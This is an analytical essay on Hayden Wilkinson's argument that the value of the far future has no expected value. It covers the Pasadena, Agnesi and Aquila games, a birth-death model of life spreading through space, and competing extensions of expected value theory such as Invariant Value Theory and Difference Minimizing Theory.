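# Hayden Wilkinson's "The Unexpected Value of the Future" and Undefined Expected Value

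## Gambles with no expected value, and why they matter for ethics

Hayden Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that on a plausible model of the far future, the future's total value has no expected value, not even an infinite one. If so, anyone who weighs all lives equally, adds up their value and ranks options by expected value alone can never judge one real-world option better than another. Wilkinson finds this absurd and looks for a way to avoid it without giving up those commitments.

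*The unexpected value of the future* first circulated in 2022 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. In that version, Wilkinson (2022) had the narrower aim of rescuing longtermism, the view that in many important decisions the best options are those that most improve the far future, and held that our evidence "requires" a probability distribution with no expected value. The peer-reviewed version, published in the journal *Ergo* on 2 March 2026 (volume 13, article 14), concerns impartial, additive, risk-neutral moral views in general, and in the abstract Wilkinson makes the weaker claim that the evidence "plausibly supports" such a distribution.

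### A game without an expected value

A prospect is an option described by the probabilities it gives to outcomes of different value. Its expected value is the sum of each possible value multiplied by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) uses the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3. If the other 99% carried a loss of £2, the expected value would be £3 − £1.98, or £1.02, regardless of the order in which the gains and losses were added. The order never affects the sum when there are finitely many outcomes, but it can when there are infinitely many.

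In 2004, Harris Nover and Alan Hájek designed a game around that failure. In their Pasadena game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, the outcome has value (2ⁿ/n) × (−1)ⁿ⁻¹. So the player gains when n is odd and loses when n is even.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
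| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 |

The last column, added from the top, is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, and its total approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. The total changes if the same numbers are reordered so that two negative terms follow each positive one, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*: 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …. Combining each positive term with the negative term right after it gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, then 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, then 1/5 − 1/10 = 1/10, and so on. The series becomes 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, in which every term is half the matching term of the original. The new total is therefore half of ln 2, about 0.347, even though the outcomes, payoffs and probabilities are the same.

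Adding the terms in a different order can give any total at all, a result known as the Riemann rearrangement theorem. The sum of the positive terms alone (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …) eventually exceeds any bound, and the sum of the negative terms alone eventually falls below any bound. To reach 345, for example, we add positive terms until the running total passes 345, then negative terms until it drops below, and keep alternating. Every term is eventually used. Because the terms shrink towards zero, the overshoots do too, so the total converges to 345.

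The game's expected value is undefined because its gains alone sum to plus infinity, its losses alone sum to minus infinity, and infinity minus infinity has no answer.

If a prospect is just an assignment of probabilities to values, it doesn't include an order of summation. Nover and Hájek used a story about cards to answer the objection that the coin supplies an order, since a first toss comes before a second. Someone writes the payoff for each possible outcome on its own card, drops the stack, and picks the cards up in a different order. The cards still specify the game completely, since each one lists what the player receives if the first head comes on a given toss, and nobody would think that the accident had made the game more or less worth playing. A player could instead throw a dart at a line one unit long, where the first half of the line has the payoff for n = 1, the next quarter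 has the payoff for n = 2, and so on. The values and probabilities are exactly those of the Pasadena game, but a single throw determines the outcome.

The problem can also arise without alternating coin tosses. Wilkinson pairs the Pasadena game with the Agnesi game, which can yield any real number v, with probability density 1/(π(1 + v²)). This is known as a Cauchy distribution. It looks like a bell-shaped curve centred on 0, with half the probability between −1 and 1, but its tails, which cover the extreme values, thin out slowly. The expected value of a continuous prospect is the integral of v times the density. Here, the gains up to some cut-off N contribute ln(1 + N²)/(2π), which is about 2.2 when N is 1,000 and about 4.4 when N is a million. This contribution grows very slowly but without limit as N increases, and the losses down to −N contribute an equal negative amount.

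Although the distribution is symmetric about 0, the average you get depends on where you cut off the tails. If you cut them off at −n and n, the two halves cancel, and the result is 0 however large n gets. If you cut them off at −n and 2n, the result tends to (ln 2)/π, about 0.22, as n grows. With cutoffs at −n and roughly 23n, it tends to 1. All three procedures cover the whole distribution in the limit. Someone who wants to say that the game is worth 0 needs a reason to prefer the symmetric cutoffs, and the definition of expected value doesn't provide one.

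### Infinite is different from undefined

The Pasadena game is a variant of the much older St Petersburg game, which grew out of a problem that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. In the St Petersburg game, the player also waits for the first head, but wins 2ⁿ if it comes on toss n and can't lose anything. Each outcome adds 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the sum, so the expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, even though the player has a three-in-four chance of winning no more than 4. The sum is infinite in any order because it has no negative terms. Expected value theory is the view that one prospect is at least as good as another exactly when its expected value is at least as high, so it ranks the St Petersburg game above every finite prize. Many people dislike this result, but the theory can't even rank the Pasadena and Agnesi games against a finite prize, because their expected values are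 undefined.

Every play of these games ends with a finite payoff. Wilkinson sets infinitely valuable outcomes aside from the start, so the problem remains even if heaven and an infinitely long happy history are impossible.

A game with no expected value causes trouble even when it is very unlikely to be played. If a prospect gives any probability p above zero, however small, to playing the Pasadena game, and probability 1 − p to anything else, then the whole prospect has no expected value either.

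1. Within the mixture, each Pasadena outcome has p times its old probability, so each term of the sum is p times its old size.
2. The old gains eventually exceed any bound. To make the shrunken gains exceed some number M, wait until the old ones exceed M/p. A fixed fraction of infinity is still infinity.
3. The other possibilities may bring gains of their own. Those can only add to the gains, so the gains of the whole mixture sum to plus infinity.
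4. The same reasoning applied to losses gives minus infinity.

The mixture's expected value is therefore undefined, whatever else the mixture contains. Even a 0.999 probability of a very good alternative doesn't help, because its gains add to a total that is already infinite and leave the total losses unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Hájek and Michael Smithson call the St Petersburg game "contagious" for a similar reason, though in that case the mixture's expected value is infinite rather than undefined.

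The proof depends heavily on extremely remote outcomes. If p is one in a trillion, the number of terms needed for the Pasadena game's gains to contribute a total of 1 to the mixture has more than 800 billion digits. This doesn't weaken the proof, but it does explain why some people suspect that the mistake is to take such outcomes at face value.

### What the Pasadena game says against decision theory

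Nover and Hájek objected that decision theory gives no guidance where it should, and a second game strengthens their objection. The Altadena game is the Pasadena game with every payoff raised by 1, so an Altadena player does better than a Pasadena player however the coin falls. Altadena is surely the better game, but comparing expected values can't show this because neither game has one.

Mark Colyvan replied in 2006 that the question of whether to play the Pasadena game is ill-posed. Colyvan also recommended using dominance reasoning (prefer the option that does better however things turn out) alongside the maximising of expected utility. Dominance settles the comparison between Altadena and Pasadena, but not whether to play the Pasadena game at all, because the player gains with probability 2/3 and loses with probability 1/3. Hájek and Nover (2006), in *Perplexing expectations*, argued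 that the decision problem is well posed. They granted that the existing axioms leave the game's value indeterminate, but suggested that further axioms about preference might determine it. Their diagnosis seems better for present purposes, because if real options have the same structure, people who decline to compare them must still choose between them.

Alan Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations In Order*, held that decision theory gives too many verdicts on the Pasadena game rather than none, one for each order of summation, and that the theory is right to be sensitive to order. On this view, fixing the order would remove the conflict. But Baker also described the Alternating St. Petersburg Game, in which payoffs the size of those in the St. Petersburg game alternate between gains and losses. Each outcome then contributes 1 or −1 to the running total, which never settles, so even a fixed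 order yields no sum. Moreover, although a sequence of tosses provides a candidate for the right order, the outcomes of the Agnesi game come in no sequence, and neither do the possible futures of humanity.

The most damaging result came from Terrence Fine in 2008. As Easwaran (2008) summarises it in *Strong and weak expectations*, an agent can put any value on the Pasadena game without contradicting one of the standard sets of decision-theoretic axioms. The axioms also permit any combination of finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games, so someone could value Pasadena at a million and Altadena at minus a million. Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, treat this as a reductio of the standard theory because it allows an agent to prefer Pasadena to Altadena, and they ask for new axioms. One could instead welcome the result because it lets a rational agent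 simply pick a number. But I agree with Hájek and Nover that the axioms are defective if they let an agent rank Altadena below Pasadena, since Altadena pays more however the coin lands. This leaves open which new axioms to adopt, and later authors have made several competing proposals for valuing these games.

### Three claims about moral value

Decision theorists could treat gambles with no expected value as curiosities while the only examples were coin games. Wilkinson brings them into ethics because three widely held claims imply that the value of the whole future is a single gamble.

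The first claim is Impartiality, which holds that the value of a life does not depend on when or where someone lives it. The second is Additivity, which ranks outcomes by the total value of the lives in them. The third is expected value theory, now applied to moral value. It is risk-neutral because it ranks gambles by their expected moral value, with no extra weight for or against risk. None of the three is a fringe view. Wilkinson cites Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and Derek Parfit for the first, John Broome for the second and John Harsanyi for the third. The claims are also weaker than they may look, because they concern which outcomes and options are better and leave open whether people must always do what is best. Someone who believes in rights or duties can therefore hold all three. Additivity is even compatible with views on which a gain matters more when it goes to someone badly off,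 provided that the value assigned to each life can reflect this before the values are added.

Together, the three claims make a powerful case for longtermism. Greaves and colleagues suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the next billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century. The expected number of future people is then at least 100 trillion. They use an earlier estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids could cut the risk of extinction by asteroid this century from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplying that reduction by 100 trillion gives 50 million lives saved in expectation, at $400 each. The calculation relies on Impartiality to count distant lives in full, on Additivity to make their number matter, and on expected value theory to treat a one-in-two-million change as a very large benefit.

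Greaves and colleagues call their figures conservative, and add that even a tiny chance of settling other solar systems would make the expected population far higher. Counting ever larger futures at ever smaller probabilities raises the problem found in the Pasadena game. Large futures might be very bad as well as very good. If their probabilities fall too slowly as their size grows, the good ones contribute plus infinity and the bad ones minus infinity, and the multiplication that produced the figure of $400 a life no longer gives an answer. Wilkinson's model of the far future, which the paper simplifies into a gamble called the Aquila game, is meant to show that this is a serious possibility.

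Suppose that every available option leads to a future with undefined expected value. Expected value theory makes option A at least as good as option B exactly when A's expected value is at least as high as B's, so neither option is at least as good as the other. They are not equally good either, because that would require their expected values to match. For the same reason, A is not even as good as itself. Preventing a famine would be neither better than causing one, nor worse, nor equally good. As Wilkinson points out, longtermists would lose the case for their priorities. So would anyone who used the same three claims to argue for helping people alive today.

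## The argument that the future is such a gamble

Wilkinson gives two arguments that every real option has undefined expected value. The simpler one is that somebody might one day play a Pasadena game with moral value at stake. This is logically and metaphysically possible, and since we know so little about the far future, it may seem overconfident to give it a probability of exactly zero. Any option with a nonzero probability of leading to the game also has undefined expected value.

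Wilkinson doubts this argument for two reasons. The first is that, on a view associated with Timothy Williamson, a person's evidence includes everything they know. Perhaps we know that nobody will play the game, because some physical law rules out any device that could run it. Wilkinson also suggests that we might know this because people could face infinitely many games but will only ever face finitely many. This last suggestion seems weak, because the same reasoning would let someone "know" in advance that any particular game will go unplayed, including games that people later play.

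The other, more serious reason is that giving every outcome some probability doesn't require giving every probability distribution some probability. Suppose the future could be worth any positive whole number n, and someone gives each n a probability of 1/2ⁿ. Every outcome then has some probability, yet the expected value is only 2. This person is open-minded about how good the future could be without giving any probability to a Pasadena game.

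### A model of life spreading through space

The second argument starts from a time t, perhaps a thousand or a billion years away, after which we can make no specific predictions and can only extend physical trends that were already under way. Life may well end before t, but Wilkinson thinks it would be "wildly overconfident" to be certain of that. So every option we have carries some chance of life continuing beyond t, whatever happens then.

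Wilkinson models life after t as a number of separate clusters. While all life shares one planet, a single disaster can end it, and a constant yearly risk of disaster makes a very long future very unlikely. Spreading out makes extinction less likely. If ten clusters each independently have a 1% chance of dying out in a given century, the chance that all ten die out in that century is 1 in 10²⁰.

Cosmology gives a reason to expect independence. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so distant regions will eventually move apart too fast for anything, even light, to cross between them, and a plague or war in one could never reach another. *La polémica del multiverso* (2020) calls such regions "disconnected universes", Arthur Eddington's term.

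The rest of the model consists of four assumptions:

- Each cluster founds new clusters at a rate λ and dies at a rate μ, independently of the others.
- The founding rate λ is at least as high as the death rate μ, which Wilkinson defends only as possible.
- Total value is proportional to the number of cluster-years. Two clusters that last 500 years each make 1,000 cluster-years. This ignores growth inside each cluster.
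- The average cluster-year is equally likely to be good or bad, by the same amount, and this doesn't depend on how many cluster-years there are.

The first assumption describes a birth-death process. According to *Birth-death processes* (2013), Kendall introduced the version with constant rates per individual in 1948.

Wilkinson simplifies the resulting distribution into the Aquila game, whose probability density is a/(b + |v|^(3/2)), where a and b are positive constants. When |v| is large, the density is roughly proportional to |v|^(-3/2). The chance that |v| exceeds a given large value then falls only with the square root of that value, so exceeding a value 100 times as large is only ten times less likely. Because size grows faster than probability shrinks, the gains, weighted by probability, sum to plus infinity and the losses to minus infinity. Wilkinson's December 2022 draft left out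 b, and without it the density rises so steeply near zero that the probabilities can't add up to 1. Adding b fixes this while barely changing the tails.

The Skewed Aquila game drops the assumption that good and bad futures are equally likely. It has one constant, a₁, for positive values and another, a₂, for negative values. If very good futures are nine times as likely as equally bad ones, a₁ is nine times a₂.

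### When the model produces an Aquila game

How well the Aquila game represents the model depends on the two rates. Wilkinson gives the exact density in a footnote, for a process that starts with one cluster:

p(v) = √(μ/λ) × I₁(2|v|√(λμ)) / (2|v| × e^((λ+μ)|v|))

Here I₁ is a modified Bessel function, and I₁(z) is close to eᶻ/√(2πz) when z is large. The formula comes from work by Donald McNeil in 1970. Gani and McNeil, in *Joint distributions of random variables and their integrals*, describe that work as giving the distribution of a quantity that builds up until a birth-death process reaches zero, which here means until the last cluster dies.

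The 2022 draft puts the approximation for I₁ into the formula and works out the result for equal rates. Doing the same for any pair of rates shows that, for large |v|, the density behaves like

|v|^(-3/2) × exp(−(√λ − √μ)²|v|).

This calculation and the three cases below follow from the formula, but they are not Wilkinson's. The first factor is the Aquila tail. The second is an exponential cut-off, which eventually dominates the first unless λ = μ.

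The average total number of cluster-years is easier to find by summing the expected number of clusters over all future years. If there is one cluster at the start, the expected number after s years is e^((λ−μ)s).

**Clusters die faster than they found new ones (λ < μ).** The expected number of clusters shrinks towards zero, and the sum is 1/(μ − λ). Suppose each cluster has a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in any year. If its yearly chance of founding a new one is 0.9 in 10,000, the average total is 100,000 cluster-years. If that chance is 0.99 in 10,000, the average is a million. Both totals are finite, so the future has an ordinary expected value.

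**If the rates are equal (λ = μ)**, the cut-off disappears and leaves the Aquila tail. Life is certain to die out eventually, so every possible total is finite. But the chance that any life remains after s years is 1/(1 + λs), and if it does, there are 1 + λs clusters on average. The expected number of clusters therefore stays at one forever, which makes the expected total infinite.

**When founding is faster than dying (λ > μ)**, life has a probability of 1 − μ/λ of never dying out, which would make the total infinite. With a founding chance of 1.01 in 10,000, this probability is about 1%. The formula covers only the futures in which life ends, so its probabilities add up to μ/λ instead of 1. Among those futures, the cut-off applies again and the average total is finite, at 1/(λ − μ).

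| Rates | Chance of an infinite total | Average of the finite totals |
|---|---|---|
| λ < μ | 0 | 1/(μ − λ) |
| λ = μ | 0 | Infinite |
| λ > μ | 1 − μ/λ | 1/(λ − μ) |

Wilkinson writes that the distribution lacks an expectation whenever μ ≤ λ. When λ > μ, it lacks one only because some totals are infinite, and Wilkinson excludes infinite value at the outset. Only λ = μ gives a future that is certain to be finite and still has no expected value.

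One could respond by letting the infinite totals back in, but that raises the different problem of how to compare outcomes that contain infinite value. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, defend a principle called Sum of Differences, which compares two worlds place by place (or person by person) and adds up the differences. Suppose one world has values 0, 1, 1 at its first three places, another has 1, 0, 0, and both have 1 at every later place. Both totals are infinite, but the differences are −1, 1 and 1, followed by zeros, so the first world is better by 1.

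This lets us ignore the rest of an infinite world when our actions affect only a finite part of it. It helps less if λ is greater than μ, because saving the first cluster might then add infinitely many good or bad lives. Tarsney and Wilkinson say that substantial problems remain unresolved for actions with infinite predictable effects. They also treat undefined expected value over finite outcomes as a separate challenge, so a solution to one problem needn't solve the other.

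### Uncertainty about the rates

Uncertainty about the rates can create the problem even without exact equality or any infinite totals. This matters because anyone who spreads their credence (degree of belief) smoothly over possible values of λ and μ will give exact equality a probability of zero, so an argument that required it would seem to fail.

When λ is below μ, the average total is 1 divided by the gap μ − λ. If, among these cases, the gap is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 in 10,000 per year, gaps in the top nine-tenths of this range contribute about 23,000 cluster-years to the overall average. Gaps between a hundredth and a tenth of the maximum are ten times less likely but bring totals about ten times as large, so they contribute another 23,000. The same is true of each smaller band, and there are infinitely many of them, so the overall average is infinite even though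 every total is finite and every particular gap has a finite average. If each future may be good or bad, the expected value of the future is undefined.

The credence can be spread unevenly, as long as the probability density of the gap stays above some positive level near zero. The resulting tail has a density proportional to |v|^(-2), as in the Agnesi game. It is thinner than Aquila's tail but still thick enough to make the expected value undefined.

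If the density instead falls to zero in proportion to the gap, the overall average is finite. We could not determine by observation which shape is right, because the difference concerns gaps too small to measure. But the positive density seems more natural, because foundings and deaths have different causes, and someone whose credence falls to zero exactly where the two rates are equal would need a reason.

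The argument also needs the clusters at this point. A single civilisation with an unknown death rate μ would last 1/μ years on average, and the average of 1/μ diverges if the density stays positive near μ = 0. But a death rate of zero is an extreme case, and it's reasonable to think that life on one planet always faces some minimum risk. With many clusters, the gap can be close to zero even if every cluster is quite fragile.

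### Limits to growth, shared disasters and skew

Wilkinson considers three objections to the model. The first is that growth can't continue forever. Wilkinson replies that we don't know this, and that the model doesn't require eternal exponential growth. According to the 2022 draft, some credence in linear or even logarithmic growth would be enough. The equal-rates case supports the second part of the reply, since the expected number of clusters doesn't grow overall, and grows only linearly in the futures where life survives.

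However, the model does need the total to have no upper limit. If the future can't be better than some amount B or worse than −B, its expected value lies between them. The cosmology that isolates the clusters suggests such a limit. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), which Wilkinson cites on isolation, also describes how accelerating expansion puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Anyone starting from Earth could only ever affect a finite region. Clusters can't keep multiplying within it forever, and its matter and usable energy are finite too.

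Wilkinson mentions a way around this objection. Some physicists have explored whether a civilisation could create new "baby universes" and perhaps enter them, and Wilkinson calls this a live possibility while admitting that the science is far from settled. The standard cosmological model could also be wrong. So the objection doesn't refute Wilkinson's model, but it makes that model a good deal less likely than it seems from the talk of drifting galaxies, because most of its probability has to come from speculative physics.

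The second objection is that one event might destroy every cluster at once, such as an exotic physical process that makes life impossible everywhere. With equal rates and one starting cluster, even a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of such an event reduces the average total from infinity to a billion cluster-years. Wilkinson replies that such an event may be physically impossible. We should give that possibility some probability, so the overall prospect is a mixture that includes the Aquila game.

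The third objection is that good and bad futures aren't equally likely. Wilkinson agrees, and thinks that future people will probably try to make their descendants happy and will succeed more often than chance. Others may be more pessimistic. The Skewed Aquila game covers both views, because its gains and its losses both still have infinite sums when one is more likely than the other.

This reply assumes that the quality of life is independent of how much life there is. But miserable civilisations might tend to collapse or reform, so that bad futures become ever rarer relative to good ones as size increases. If the density of losses fell as |v|^(-5/2), for example, the losses would have a finite sum, and the expected value would be plus infinity rather than undefined. Wilkinson could answer that we should give some probability to independence, and a small probability would again be enough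 to make the expected value undefined.

### Whether a tiny credence has to count

Each of these replies requires some credence above zero, so the argument depends on whether we must give it. The doubts about the Pasadena game also apply here. A critic can accept that life might survive past t, and that the future might be larger than any given number, and still give zero probability to this particular distribution. Wilkinson himself makes this point about outcomes and distributions, but it has less force against the cluster model. The Pasadena game's payoffs are arbitrary, while the model's distribution follows from a few claims about physics and the behaviour of clusters. To give it zero probability, one has to be certain that at least one of those claims is false. Uncertainty about the gap makes zero probability even harder to justify, because an ordinary spread of credence over the rates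 is then enough to produce the tail.

The better defence appeals to knowledge. If we know that the reachable universe is finite and that nobody can make new universes, then on Williamson's view we should set the probability of an unlimited future to zero. I don't think current cosmology gives us that knowledge, although it gives us good reason to think unlimited futures are very unlikely.

Vaden Masrani, then a graduate student in machine learning, had already argued on different grounds that the future has no expected value. In *against longtermism* (2020), Masrani pointed out that there are infinitely many possible futures, since someone might shout "1", or "2", or any other number. Masrani then imagined an infinite row of alternating black and white balls. Half of them seem to be black, but rearranging the row can make the proportion look like two-thirds or four-fifths. Masrani concluded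 that if the black balls stand for futures in which humanity is destroyed, neither the probability of destruction nor the expected size of the future has any meaning.

Masrani posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where several readers objected that its argument would also rule out ordinary estimates. In the discussion under *A case against strong longtermism*, Max Daniel noted that at a Christmas party, too, someone might shout any number, yet we can still estimate how many guests will come. Elliott Thornley made the same point about rolling a die. Another commenter, Flodorner, noted that every non-empty set allows some probability measure (a consistent assignment of probabilities). Masrani replied that the problem was choosing the right measure, not whether one exists. Daniel answered that finite cases raise the same difficulty, and that we often have good reasons to prefer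 one measure, as when physicists predict how long a radioactive atom will last.

These replies succeed against the argument from shouted numbers, but not against Wilkinson's. Wilkinson starts with a definite probability distribution over the total value of the future, which Daniel says we can have, and finds that this distribution has no expected value. The number of party guests does have an expected value, because nobody expects an enormous number of guests.

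Another reply in the forum discussion, from Owen Cotton-Barratt, does bear on both arguments. He argued that if we were certain of a finite universe and a finite time horizon, all the expected values would become defined again. That is correct, but it requires certainty. He also warned that discounting later lives, a familiar way of giving up Impartiality, may not help, because we may have some credence in growth so extreme that it can outpace any fixed discount rate.

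Masrani's follow-up, *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, came closer to Wilkinson's first argument, more than a year before the working paper. It used the Pasadena game to show that a tiny chance of playing it after dinner leaves someone unable to choose between pizza and Chinese food. Masrani blamed the demand that we attach a credence to every possibility, and preferred to treat probabilities as tools to use only where they help. We may then simply assume that nobody will play the game, as long as we can defend that assumption, which is easy enough for a strange coin game. To answer the cluster model in the same way, we would have to defend the assumption that the future has a limit, and the evidence for that is strong but incomplete.

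## Extending expected value theory without giving up risk neutrality

A theory can agree with expected value theory wherever expected values exist and also rank some options that lack them. Wilkinson tests several such extensions on five simplified choices in which every option leads to some version of the Aquila game.

- No Change: someone picks one of two breakfast cereals, and both lead to the same Aquila game. The options should be equally good.
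- Improving the Present: saving a child's life adds a fixed value s to every outcome and changes nothing else. Saving the child should be better.
- Improving the Future: a campaign for better political institutions makes very good futures likelier and very bad ones less likely. Campaigning should be better.
- Reducing Extinction Risk: an intervention raises the probability that the game happens at all, where extinction has value 0. This should be an improvement if the game skews towards good futures, a change for the worse if it skews towards bad ones, and neither if it is symmetric.
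- Multifarious Changes: the options differ in several of these ways at once. The right ranking is often unclear, but Wilkinson thinks that a theory should supply one, because real choices look like this.

Two numbers, r and l, capture most of what matters here. Suppose that, for large v, an option has a chance of about r/√v of a value above v and about l/√v of a value below −v. In the symmetric Aquila game, r = l. Saving the child changes neither number, reducing extinction risk multiplies both by the same factor, and campaigning raises r and lowers l.

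### Comparing options in pairs

Mark Colyvan proposed Relative Expectation Theory in 2008. On this theory, we compare two options by averaging the difference in their values across the possible states of the world, rather than valuing each option separately. If the same coin determines both games, Altadena pays 1 more than Pasadena in every state, so it is better by 1.

Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, points out that this fails if each game has its own coin. A large gain in one game can then coincide with any result in the other, so the positive differences again sum to plus infinity and the negative ones to minus infinity. Colyvan's version also requires that the choice not affect the probabilities of the states, which is a serious limitation if the choice is about preventing a disaster. Colyvan and Alan Hájek suggested in 2016 matching states of equal probability, such as a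 coin landing heads and a die landing on an even number. Meacham objects that a very slight difference between the two coins' biases would stop the states from matching, although it should hardly affect which game is better.

The stronger version orders each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares them position by position: median with median, 90th percentile with 90th percentile, and so on. The quantile function v_O(P) gives the value lying a fraction P of the way up option O's distribution. The relative expectation of A over B is

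RE(A, B) = ∫₀¹ (v_A(P) − v_B(P)) dP,

and A is at least as good as B if this is zero or more. When both options have finite expected values, RE is just the difference between them.

This handles the first three cases. Two identical games have identical quantile functions, so RE is 0. Saving the child raises the whole function by s, so RE is s. The campaign raises the function in some places and never lowers it, so RE is positive.

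For reducing extinction risk, however, RE is undefined. If an option's probability of exceeding v is r/√v, the value at distance x from the top of its distribution is about r²/x². Suppose the intervention gives probability p of the game and doing nothing gives a smaller probability q. Their quantile functions then differ by about (p² − q²)r²/x² near the top and about −(p² − q²)l²/x² near the bottom. The top contributes an infinite positive amount to RE and the bottom an infinite negative amount, so their sum is undefined. Multifarious Changes usually fails for the same reason.

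Earlier authors accepted a similar gap because it isn't obvious how the Pasadena game should compare with getting nothing. Wilkinson replies that we can't accept a gap that covers every decision affecting whether humanity survives, which seems right given his model of the future. Paul Bartha's 2016 approach doesn't fill the gap either. According to Meacham, it yields no recommendation until we add substantive assumptions about the agent's preferences.

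### Long-run averages

In *Strong and weak expectations*, Kenny Easwaran starts from the idea that the long-run payout of repeated plays might constrain the value of a single play. An option has a weak expectation of w if, for any margin of error, the chance that the average payout of n independent plays falls within that margin of w approaches 1 as n grows. Weak Expectation Theory ranks options by their weak expectations.

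In the Pasadena game, the average payoff per play converges to ln 2 in a weak sense: at any particular late stage, the average is probably close to ln 2. A single endless series of plays is not certain to settle there, because enormous payoffs keep pushing the average away, though less and less often.

The Aquila game has no weak expectation. In 100 plays, the largest payoff is typically one that a single play has about a 1-in-100 chance of exceeding. Because that chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the payoff, the largest payoff is about 10,000 times a typical one. Divided by 100, it still adds about 100 times a typical payoff to the average, so the average of 100 plays is about 100 times as spread out as a single play. Wilkinson describes the average as just as spread out as a single play, which is true of the Agnesi game but understates the problem here. Weak Expectation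 Theory can't rank the options in any of the five cases.

Long-run averages are also a doubtful guide to a single gamble. In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth. The objection seems especially strong for the future of humanity, which happens only once.

### Cutting off extreme values

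In 2014 Easwaran considered a more powerful method, Principal Value Theory. We count every outcome above n or below −n as 0, calculate the expected value, and let n grow. If the result approaches a limit, that limit is the option's principal value. The Pasadena game's principal value is again ln 2. According to Meacham, Easwaran stayed agnostic about the theory because he had no principled argument for it.

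The method needs a restriction. Suppose we have an equal chance of playing the St Petersburg game or its negative, in which every gain becomes a loss. Cutting this off at −n and n always gives 0. But if we add 1 to every payoff, the result keeps moving between about 1/2 and about 1 as n grows, because at some cutoffs we keep a large loss and drop the gain that should balance it. Easwaran therefore requires "stable tails", which guarantees that adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the principal value. The Aquila game satisfies this condition.

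Wilkinson writes in one footnote that Principal Value Theory can deal with the first three cases and that it can compare all five pairs. Neither claim is quite right. With cutoffs at −n and n, an Aquila-type game has a value of about (r − l)√n. For the symmetric game this is 0, and adding s to every outcome makes it s, so the theory gives the right answers in No Change, Improving the Present and the symmetric version of Reducing Extinction Risk. But every positively skewed game has a principal value of plus infinity. In those cases the theory can't rank a future with better odds above one with worse odds, or even rank saving a child above doing nothing. It gives the right answer in Improving the Future only if the campaign changes the direction of the skew, or moves the game to or from perfect symmetry.

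Meacham's Difference Minimizing Theory removes this defect by combining the cutoff with a comparison of quantiles. We subtract one quantile function from the other, ignore the places where the difference is larger than n, and let n grow. This allows two infinitely good options to differ by a definite amount. Meacham states the theory for options with countably many states, but the same procedure works for the Aquila game and ranks the options in all five cases.

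### Cutting off equal probabilities

Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, introduced Invariant Value Theory, which removes equal amounts of probability from the two ends of the distribution instead of cutting at equal values. The invariant value of an option is

IV(O) = lim ∫ v_O(P) dP, taken from ε to 1 − ε, as ε shrinks to 0.

If ε is 0.01, we ignore the worst 1% and the best 1% of the distribution. When an option has a finite expected value, its invariant value equals that expected value. Any option whose distribution is symmetric about some value v has invariant value v, with no condition on the tails. So an equal chance of the St Petersburg game or its negative has invariant value 0, and adding 1 to every payoff raises this to 1.

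For an Aquila-type game, integrating r²/x² from ε upwards gives about r²/ε at the top, and the bottom gives about −l²/ε. The truncated value is therefore about

(r² − l²)/ε.

This is 0 for the symmetric game and grows without limit for a positively skewed one. Wilkinson therefore adds a pairwise version, marked with an asterisk, which integrates v_A(P) − v_B(P) between the same two limits. If the campaign raises r and lowers l, its lead grows as ε shrinks. An intervention that raises the chance of survival from q to p leads by about (p² − q²)(r² − l²)/ε, which is positive exactly when the future is positively skewed.

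The table shows how the theories fare with Aquila games. For Multifarious Changes, where the right answer is often unclear, it shows only whether a theory gives a definite ranking.

| Theory | No Change | Improving the Present | Improving the Future | Reducing Extinction Risk | Multifarious Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Expectation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Weak Expectation | No | No | No | No | No |
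| Principal Value | Yes | If symmetric | If the direction of skew changes | If symmetric | Rarely |
| Difference Minimizing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invariant Value, pairwise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The failure of Independence

Independence is the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never changes their ranking. Expected value theory satisfies it whenever the expected values are finite. Wilkinson acknowledges that Invariant Value Theory violates it, and so does Meacham's theory.

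The formula shows how. A symmetric game with r = l = 1/2 ties with a sure outcome of 0. We can mix both the game and the sure outcome, half and half, with a second game that has r = 1 and l = 0.

1. The symmetric game's mixture has r = 3/4 and l = 1/4. Its truncated value is about (9/16 − 1/16)/ε, or 1/(2ε).
2. The sure outcome's mixture has r = 1/2 and l = 0, so its truncated value is about 1/(4ε).
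3. The first mixture leads by 1/(4ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

Adding the same thing to two equally good options has made them infinitely far apart in value. Mixing averages the values of r and l, but the theory uses their squares. The third game can include losses, since any game with r greater than l has the same effect, with a lead of (r − l)/(4ε).

This matters for the problem the theory is meant to solve. Suppose survival would lead to a symmetric gamble, which taken alone is exactly as good as extinction. If there is also a separate chance of a future that skews towards the good, replacing extinction with the symmetric gamble becomes infinitely valuable. Since our real prospects are mixtures of many models, we couldn't evaluate survival on one model without knowing what all the others contain.

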